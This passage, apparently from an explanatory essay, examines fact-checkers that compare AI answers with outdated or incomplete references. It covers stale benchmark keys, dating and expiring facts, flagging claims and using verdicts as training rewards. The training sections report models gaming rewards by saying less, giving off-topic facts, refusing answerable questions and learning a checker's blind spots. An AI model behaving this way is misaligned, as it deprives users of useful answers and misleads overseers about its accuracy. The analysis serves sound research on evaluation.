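| "Dr Lund's office is in room 5.07" (current) | Contradicted: a false alarm | Supported, correctly |
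| "Dr Lund's office is in room 4.12" (outdated) | Supported: a missed error | Contradicted, correctly |

The assistant's source of facts largely determines which mistake is more common. A grounded assistant usually reads the same directory as the checker, so it gives the old room and the checker passes the answer. Because the answer is faithful to the directory, checking it against the directory again won't reveal the error. False alarms occur when the assistant has newer information than the checker, for example because the student pasted in an email about the move.

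The verdict on a true claim also depends on whether the fact is new or changed. If Dr Lund had joined in January, after the last update, the checker would return "not found" for her room. Because she moved instead, the directory still lists her old room, which contradicts the new one because a lecturer normally has one office. A policy of blocking contradicted claims and only marking those not found would therefore block true claims about the new room of everyone who has moved, though a developer might reasonably choose it.

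A single event can cause thousands of these false contradictions. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) turns the official tables of this reform into questions for language models. Bình Dương, for example, was a province and is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. A checker using a table from June 2025 would reject that statement because the table shows Bình Dương as a separate province.

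### Outdated answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and its answer key is the reference. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated the keys of five popular benchmarks had become. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, and a search program to look up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. One key still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

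| Benchmark | Questions whose answers can change | Share of those with an outdated answer | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

Eight models then answered the questions whose answers can change. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 8% and 24% of the answers matched the current facts but counted as wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks. It also gave the most up-to-date answers, so it had more correct answers that an outdated answer key could mark wrong.

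These figures are approximate. Human reviewers judged only about 90% of 105 looked-up answers accurate, so some apparent changes are mistakes in the search. The figure for BoolQ is suspiciously high, since its questions have yes-or-no answers and random guesses would match the key half the time.

BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, so Jiang and colleagues could test how old text affects a model. Without the passages, the answers of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the old answer key. With the passages, they matched the current facts 12.2 points less often than they matched the key.

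### One outdated passage in the input

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect on a larger scale in *HoH*. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model write a question about each change. This produced 96,124 questions, each with a current answer, an outdated answer and the source sentences for both.

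In one test on 10,000 of these questions, models received a passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages. The researchers then added one outdated passage. The prompt gave the date of every passage and told the models to prefer the latest information.

| Model | Correct answers, without and with the outdated passage | Wrong or misleading answers, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93%, 81% | 4%, 15% |
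| Llama 3.1 8B | 89%, 69% | 5%, 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77%, 54% | 4%, 20% |

In the remaining cases, the models expressed uncertainty. Irrelevant passages did much less damage. Increasing their number from two to six lowered the largest model's share of correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

Ranking newer documents higher only partly solved the problem. Compared with a search that ignored dates, it cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current document in the top five from 87% to 70%. Real collections may behave differently, because the outdated documents in this study were earlier versions of the same articles and closely resembled the current ones.

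Newer models have the same weakness. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules in which official advice or doctrine had changed. They showed each model one outdated document per question and counted only the questions it had already answered correctly unaided. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

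Without an instruction to follow the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to match it, and a Qwen model changed 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their training, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Developers give grounded assistants much the same instruction, and a checker that read the same document would pass the resulting answers.

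Phan and Nguyen found a smaller effect when models were given old and new passages about Vietnam together. Small models that had not learned of the reform in training gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions. Five models that had learned of it did so for at most 5%, though they also differed from the others in size or maker.

### Recording when a fact held

The simplest remedy is to date each version of the reference. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, numbers its releases and lists what changed in each. In October 2026, its maintainers corrected the answer key for acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. They had kept the models' replies, so they could rescore them without rerunning the models.

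A dated copy of a reference supports conclusions only about its date, and some facts change within days. In *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, the correct answers to 56 of 85 questions differed between 14 and 16 September 2026. Four answers from a slightly larger set were right on the 14th, wrong on the 15th and right again on the 16th.

The date of a document is also a poor guide to the dates of the facts in it. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2023 may discuss events from 2020, while one from 2018 may state a fact that stayed true until 2022. Dating each fact is therefore more precise. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, distinguish when something happened from when someone entered it. Schmelzeisen (2021), in *Wikidated 1.0*, describes how Wikidata lets editors record a period of validity and a rank that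 separates current values from historical ones.

If the directory gave Dr Lund's rooms as "4.12, until January" and "5.07, from January", the checker could label the claim about room 4.12 "outdated" and tell the student that Dr Lund has moved to 5.07. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses lists of past office-holders in this way. If a model names someone who held the post earlier, the answer is outdated, and if the name is not on the list, the model made it up.

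Stating when a fact stopped being true also helps language models. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old documents and dated the question either before or after the advice changed. The dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

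But somebody has to enter the end date, and until then an old entry looks current. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that Wikidata still listed the electronics company Roku in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. About three quarters of the headquarters entries in that paper's audit of questions on obscure subjects were out of date. Many entries have no dates at all. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found that 99% of 2,533 Premier League footballers in Wikidata had at least one dated team, but only 3.9% had a date for the number of matches played, the next best-dated property.

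### Letting entries expire

Where nobody records when a fact ended, a system can stop trusting an entry after a set time. Suppose 2% of lecturers change rooms each month. If every entry has the same chance of changing, the share still current after t months is:

share current = 0.98ᵗ

If 2% of the current entries go out of date each month, about 78% (0.98¹²) are still current after a year. A developer who wants at least 90% of the entries to be current has to update them at least every five months.

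The formula also shows how likely a contradicted claim is to be false. Suppose an assistant has a newer source than the year-old directory and makes 1,000 claims about rooms, of which 50 are wrong. If the directory lists everyone, it contradicts about 205 of the 950 true claims, because those lecturers have moved. It also contradicts the 50 wrong claims, unless they name the old room. Only about one in five contradicted claims is therefore false. If the assistant instead copies all 1,000 rooms from the directory, the checker passes every claim, although about 215 are out of date.

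A claim that a list is complete usually becomes false much sooner than a typical entry does, because one change is enough to make it false. If each of the 200 lecturers in a directory has an independent 2% chance of moving in a given month, the chance that nobody has moved after one month is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (2016) suggests attaching timestamps to statements of completeness for this reason. The university could withdraw its statement that the directory is complete after a few weeks, and the checker would then return "not found" for a lecturer missing from the directory instead of rejecting the claim about them.

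Different kinds of fact need different expiry times. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from those whose answers are likely to change within an hour to those whose answers never change. A language model assigned the classes, and people agreed with it on 76% of a sample. For 1,121 of the questions, how often the answer changes depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games but doesn't change between them.

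How often people edit an entry is a poor guide to these speeds because most edits have other causes. Shrinivasan and Razniewski examined 200 changes to footballers' Wikidata entries and found that only 9% reflected a change in the world. The rest were late additions and corrections.

The assumption of a steady rate can also fail. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a review of 17 medical guidelines that estimated at most 90% were still valid after 3.6 years and about half were outdated after 5.8 years. At a steady rate, 84% would still have been valid after 5.8 years. The reviewers recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. Individual recommendations can go out of date sooner. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites evidence that about 20% of them were out of date within three years, and notes that guideline developers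 struggle to keep to their review dates.

In Vietnam, nearly all the changes came on one day. Only 127 of the 10,035 wards were not merged, divided or renamed in the reform, so no monthly rate of change would have given a sensible expiry date. A system can instead mark facts as stale when it detects the event that changed them. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for AI programming assistants that records how good the evidence for a fact is separately from whether the fact is fresh. When the source of a fact changes, the memory refuses any query that depends on that fact until the fact is rebuilt. This works for software files because a program can monitor them, but a university directory has no such connection to the offices it describes.

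### Checking again with a fresher source

Another remedy is to look up flagged claims in a newer source. If the facilities office has a current list of rooms, a second check there would clear the claim that Dr Lund is in room 5.07. But the claim that she is in room 4.12 would not get this second check, because the old directory supports it. To catch such errors, the checker also has to re-examine claims it has passed, starting with the kinds of fact that change fastest.

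The second source can also introduce mistakes. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) compared the labels in several fact-checking collections with fresh evidence from Google's AI search. For 57 of 500 claims from AVeriTeC, three language models given the new evidence agreed on a different label from the collection's. The researchers attributed these cases to outdated or incomplete evidence in the collection. Removing the 57 claims raised their system's accuracy from 78% to 88%, but removing claims where models disagree with the label would probably raise accuracy even if the labels were right.

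In one example, AVeriTeC labels as true the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks do not protect the general public from coronavirus. According to the fresh evidence, the Surgeon General discouraged the public from wearing masks in early 2020, and officials later reversed the advice. Given this evidence, all three models classified the claim as false. But a later reversal doesn't change what someone said earlier, so the original label looks more defensible than the updated one.

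### Which source has precedence

When an old source and a new one disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing between them, and the obvious one is to use the newest statement. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system that discards superseded facts before a language model sees them. In the paper's tests, the order in which facts arrived is the only sign of which is current. A system that relies on this order will mistake an old memo for current information if someone uploads it late.

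The simple rule does well on many tests because nearly all their wrong passages are older than the right ones. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test of 144 questions in which newer pages could also mislead. Some of these pages answered a slightly different question, some repeated old news under a new date, and some contained invented facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 71% of the questions correctly when given only the right evidence, 65% when the researchers added outdated pages, and 34% when all the kinds of misleading page were present and the pages' web addresses were hidden.

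Language models also tend to favour text that looks recent. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, put artificial dates on passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. The dates alone moved some passages by up to 95 places. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking documents by date as well as relevance lowered the share of correct answers overturned by old documents. The drop was 5 to 10 percentage points, but it occurred only when the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

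A rule of precedence should therefore depend on who made a statement and what kind of fact it concerns, as well as when it was made. The university might decide that a notice from the facilities office overrides any earlier directory entry, but that a newer post on a student forum does not. If the forum lists Dr Lund in room 5.07 and the directory lists her in 4.12, the assistant can show both rooms with their dates and suggest asking the department. For prizes, a later entry should add to the earlier ones instead of replacing them.

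## What to do with a flagged claim, in use and in training

Suppose a draft answer mentions Dr Lund's 2023 teaching prize, but the checker finds no entry for it, even with a current prize list and a good search. The developer has to decide what the student sees. The assistant can mark the claim, hedge it, search again, send it to staff, remove it or withhold the whole answer.

Marking the claim for the student is the least demanding use of a flag. The mark has to appear beside the right claim and should state what the checker did. A student can act on "Not in the prize list, which may be incomplete" but not on "unverified". A second search makes sense if the first may have missed an entry or if another source might hold the fact. If the claim goes to a member of staff, they need to see it together with the entries the checker compared it with.

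Removing a flagged claim requires much more from the developer, who needs a fair estimate of how often such claims are false. The student never learns that the claim existed, so they can't correct a mistaken removal.

A hedge such as "probably" also needs an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) describes another kind of hedge, which replaces an unsupported detail with a coarser statement. If the records list Dr Lund on the fourth floor but give no room number, the assistant can write "on the fourth floor" instead of "in room 4.12". The method uses one threshold for the detailed claim and another for the coarser one, and sets both on separate examples so that answers contain few unsupported statements.

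Withholding the whole answer also discards its supported claims, so it suits cases where the flagged claim is the answer, such as the dose of a drug. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how withholding can make results misleading. Its method removes claims so that a chosen share of answers should contain nothing unsupported. With a target of 95%, GPT-4o-mini's answers met this standard 97% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. But the method had removed every claim from about nine answers in ten, and these empty answers counted as fully supported. Among the remaining answers, only about 74% and 63% met the standard.

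### When removal pays

Suppose that removing a true claim costs 1 and letting a false one through costs 4. If q is the chance that a flagged claim is false, the expected costs are:

remove: 1 × (1 − q)

keep: 4 × q

Keeping and removing the claim do equal expected harm when q, the chance that it is false, is 1/5, so removal is better when q exceeds 20%. In general, the threshold is the harm of removing a true claim divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of keeping a false one.

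The value of q comes from the suspicion formula. The table assumes the assistant makes 1,000 claims of each kind, 5% of them are false, and the search misses one existing entry in 20. It also assumes the records neither support nor explicitly contradict the false claims. The timetable is complete, and the prize list covers 60% of the true claims.

| Record | True claims flagged | False claims flagged | Chance that a flagged claim is false | Cost of removing them all | Cost of keeping them all |
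|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 48 | 50 | 51% | 48 | 200 |
| Prize list | 409 | 50 | 11% | 409 | 200 |

The assistant should therefore remove the claim that Dr Lund teaches Statistics 201, and keep but mark the claim about her prize. If 30% of the assistant's prize claims were false, it would be better to remove the prize claim too.

The harm from a mistake also differs between claims. A student who plans a semester around a course that Dr Lund doesn't teach loses a lot. If that mistake is 10 times as bad as leaving out a true claim, the threshold falls to 9%. Mentioning a false prize in passing may do no more harm than leaving out a real one, which would put the threshold at 50%.

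A third option is to have a person check the claim. If a check carries a penalty of 0.3 and always settles whether the claim is true, it beats both keeping and removing the claim whenever q is between 7.5% and 70%. Both of Dr Lund's claims fall in that range, but staff would check about nine prize claims for every false one they found, compared with only two timetable claims. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) builds a similar rule for scientific claims, with separate penalties for wrongly affirming a claim, wrongly rejecting one and declining to decide.

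### How readers respond to marks

These calculations assume that a mark leaves readers with roughly the right amount of doubt. Experiments suggest that marks change readers' trust, but often only a little and not always in the right claims.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. Most versions carried an indicator, such as a confidence label, a percentage or a row of source icons, and the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated answers marked "high confidence" 3.77 and those marked "low confidence" 3.62. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so they also struggled to spot errors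 on their own. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

In interviews with eight other people, the same researchers found little agreement about what a confidence mark means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that matched the source. One thought that "high confidence" meant the system had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

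Marking individual passages has side effects. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which 4,927 Americans read answers from Google's AI Overviews. Some saw orange highlighting on text in which the model had low confidence, and others also saw green highlighting on high-confidence text. Both versions lowered trust in the whole answer, and the orange-only version lowered it more. People who saw highlighting also spent less time evaluating the results, though a warning should make them spend more. Links to references raised trust about equally whether or not the links were valid. A checker that shows a citation beside a claim it has wrongly passed could therefore make the error more convincing.

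Both experiments mainly measured how much people believed, but a useful mark should help people believe what is true. Two smaller pieces of evidence are encouraging. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) tested warnings tailored to the answers of a retrieval-based system. It reported that people who saw them answered 81% of questions correctly even when the system's output contained many fabrications, and did better than people who saw standard warnings or none. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), an indicator showing how well a passage had been verified helped people rate true passages above fabricated ones, and worked better than a label that only disclosed the use of AI.

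*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person experiment that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. A warning that makes readers doubt good and bad advice equally would produce the same pattern.

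### False alarms and unmarked claims

In the prize example, 89% of the marks would be on true claims. Readers might respond to them as people have responded to older kinds of automation. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, and people who do rely on one tend to miss problems that it didn't flag. *HoT* (2025) cites an earlier finding that good highlights save time while poor ones make readers less accurate. In computer security, the problem is called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 publications and covers ways to filter, rank and group alerts before an analyst sees them.

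Neither Warren and colleagues nor Li and Aral tested how people respond after learning, over many answers, that most marks are false alarms, so their results can't show how many false alarms readers will tolerate. It is probably safer to mark individual claims only where a missing entry is informative. For prizes, one note that the list is incomplete would give students as much information as a mark on every prize.

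Marks can also affect the claims that don't have them. When people take the lack of a warning as a sign that something is true, researchers call it the implied truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labelling AI-generated images made people more likely to believe misinformation illustrated with unlabelled images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled ones. The researchers suggest the implied truth effect as one explanation, and note that an earlier study of headlines found no such spillover. One participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, raised the same worry about unhighlighted text.

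The risk seems real for readers of checked AI answers, although neither of these two studies included any. If the checker marks only what it fails to find, an unmarked claim may have support, or the checker may have skipped it because its meaning was unclear. Separate marks for "supported" and "not checked" would remove the ambiguity, but they would add clutter and perhaps cause the general loss of trust that Li and Aral observed.

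### From verdict to training signal

Developers can also use a checker's verdicts to change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each a number, the reward. Training then makes the better answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

advantage = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

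If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

The older approach uses preference labels. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had a model write several answers and scored them with FActScore, which looks up each claim in Wikipedia. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, they then used these scores to build pairs of answers. If Wikipedia supports eight of ten claims in one biography and six of ten in another, the first is preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Because FActScore treats missing and contradicted claims alike, the model also learns to avoid true claims that Wikipedia lacks.

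The alternative is to penalise only contradictions. The table scores four answers about Dr Lund under each rule.

| Answer | Reward for the share of claims supported | Reward for having no contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Her course, which the timetable lists | 1 | 1 |
| Her course, and a prize she won that the list omits | 0.5 | 1 |
| Her course, and a prize the model invented | 0.5 | 1 |
| Her course, and a room that the directory contradicts | 0.5 | 0 |

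Under the first rule, the model does best if it never mentions prizes. Under the second, it can invent them freely, and a group of answers that differ only in their prizes produces no learning signal. The list contains nothing that distinguishes the real prize from the invented one, so neither rule separates them.

A reward variant in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) can strongly discourage a model from making claims. It adds 1 for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed penalty, ε, for every claim, correct or not, so that the model doesn't pile up claims in the hope that some are right. A claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of counting as correct exceeds ε, so a developer who wants the 20% threshold from the earlier example would set ε to 0.8. But if "correct" means "on the prize list", and the list covers 60% of winners, a prize the model is certain about adds 0.6 − 0.8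 = −0.2 on average. The model would learn to leave out every prize, however reliable its knowledge.

### Penalising every claim that is not found

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with VeriScore, which searches the web for support for claims. They warn that a model can raise its share of supported claims by saying less, because it is easier to produce one safe fact than fifty. It can also give facts that are off topic. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

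The researchers tried several rewards. The last column of the table shows the share of answers that a language model judged better than the original model's. All figures are averages over six test sets.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judged better than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
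| Share supported, plus a bonus for more supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, plus a bonus for a better answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The first two rewards improved the checker's figures but made the answers worse. The answers didn't get shorter, partly because the researchers divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer whose only claim is supported therefore scores 1/2, while an answer with nine of its ten claims supported scores 9/11.

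*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce this method and four others in October 2026. The researchers trained the same base model with each method, and none gave a substantial improvement. They used only a tenth of the published training for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, so the result doesn't refute the original. They did find the same weakness in the reward, as 36% of the biographies the model wrote contained supported claims that did not address the question.

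The model trained with FAITH, another of the five methods, gave very little information. Its training rewarded agreement with very short reference answers. On biographies, its share of supported claims was the highest of any model tested, at 37%, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography.

### Penalising only contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested the opposite rule, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. For each training question, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. The model wrote an answer, a search picked the eight most relevant passages, and a larger model compared the whole answer with them. The reward was 1 if the larger model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. A separate penalty limited the trained model's drift from its original behaviour.

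They compared this with other kinds of training on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Win rate in a test of general helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Reward for the share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Reward for having no contradiction | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

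The first column is surprising because the training never penalised a claim merely for lacking support, yet unsupported claims fell by more than under the reward that penalised them directly. In biographies, the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number with support hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after).

An answer with even one contradiction gets no reward, which may explain this. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of being contradicted. An answer with 30 claims then passes 21% of the time, and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. The model therefore gains by dropping claims it is unsure of. The researchers also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, which removes the all-or-nothing risk. The model then produced correct but less relevant statements.

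The result doesn't show that the rule is safe with a sparse reference. The training questions came with web pages chosen because they were likely to cover the answer, and the researchers discarded questions with fewer than three pages. A sparse reference, such as a university's prize list, would contradict very few invented prizes. The rule also depends on a checker that distinguishes claims the reference contradicts from claims it doesn't mention, as Saeed and Razniewski instructed theirs to do. If the checker confuses the two, the reward again penalizes every claim not found in the reference.

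The model also declined to answer much more often after training. It declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, many of which cover obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. It was as accurate as before when told to guess, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. But when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, training produced very short, uninformative answers.

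How often a model declines to answer depends largely on the reward for saying "I don't know". *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward if the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. KnowRL, one of the five methods in the reproduction, gives 2, 1 and −1 for the same outcomes, which raises that threshold to 67%. Chen, Asai and colleagues reward a refusal as much as a correct answer, so the only incentive to answer comes from the part of training that keeps the model close to the original.

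*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that when a model was not penalized for declining answerable questions, it refused substantially more of them and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. In the reproduction, KnowRL runs that skipped a preparatory training stage collapsed into refusals. The released model improved its published score, but that score excludes refusals, and the model declined most of the questions.

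A developer can apply different rules to different records. The training program could penalise any claim about courses that is missing from the timetable, which is complete, but penalise claims about prizes only when the record contradicts them. None of these studies tested such a mixed rule. As with the patient's record, penalising every claim not found would be reasonable if the assistant had no other source.

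### Filtering the training text

A checker can also remove claims from a model's training text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compared ways of doing this for biographies, plot summaries and medical terms. In one version, a small model wrote the training text, a checker called MiniCheck compared each claim with the subject's Wikipedia page, and the researchers kept only the supported claims. In another, they kept the claims that the model's internal states suggested were true, according to a simple classifier.

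| Training text for Mistral-7B's biographies | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 27% |
| Model's text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 29% |
| Model's text, claims supported by Wikipedia kept | 69.5% | 11.2 | 28% |
| Model's text, claims the model seems to believe kept | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29% |

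Keeping claims at random produced half of the largest gain, so much of the improvement came with shorter answers and more refusals. Choosing the claims well added the other half. Wikipedia supported the text kept by the best filter less often than the text kept by the Wikipedia filter. The researchers think training on unfamiliar facts, even correct ones, may encourage a model to make claims about things it doesn't know.

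The researchers also admit that a correct claim can count as unsupported because the Wikipedia pages they used may be incomplete, so training may have removed true claims along with false ones. Going by the averages, supported claims fell from roughly 19 per answer to about 8, and nobody counted the true but unsupported claims the model lost.

### Using one checker to train and to evaluate

In that study, MiniCheck filtered the training text, supplied the labels for the classifier and scored the final models. MiniCheck agreed with human labels on 83% of claims in the researchers' own test. A model trained on MiniCheck's verdicts can learn the checker's mistakes, and an evaluation that uses the same checker will count those mistakes as successes.

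Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, of which 20 are false. The checker catches 15 and misses 5, all of them wrong course numbers. Training penalizes the errors the checker catches and eliminates all 15. Wrong course numbers go unpenalized, so if the model starts giving course numbers more often, the 5 may become 10. The number of errors caught would then fall from 15 to zero, while the actual number would fall only from 20 to 10. Training can also discourage true claims. If the checker rejects correct arithmetic, the model learns to avoid arithmetic, and its score rises even though its answers are less useful.

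A second checker helps if it has different weaknesses from the first. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained against contradictions found by one model and evaluated support with others. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used their own fast version of VeriScore in training and the original for evaluation. They acknowledge that the model may still have learned to produce what that family of tools scores highly, and that they did no human validation because of its cost. Two versions of the same procedure can make the same mistake, such as giving full credit to irrelevant facts.

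Changing the reference can matter as much as changing the checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked biographies first against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims the web had supported, and the methods' ranking changed.

A separate test would measure the checker's errors before and after training. People would label a random sample of claims from both versions of the model as true, false or impossible to settle, using sources beyond the training reference. They shouldn't know which version wrote a claim or whether the checker flagged it. The sample needs many claims that the checker passed, because those include the false claims it missed. If 2% of passed claims were false before training and 6% afterwards, about 500 passed claims from each version would be enough to show the difference.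 The testers should also count refusals and true claims per answer, because a model that has only learned to say less would otherwise look more accurate.
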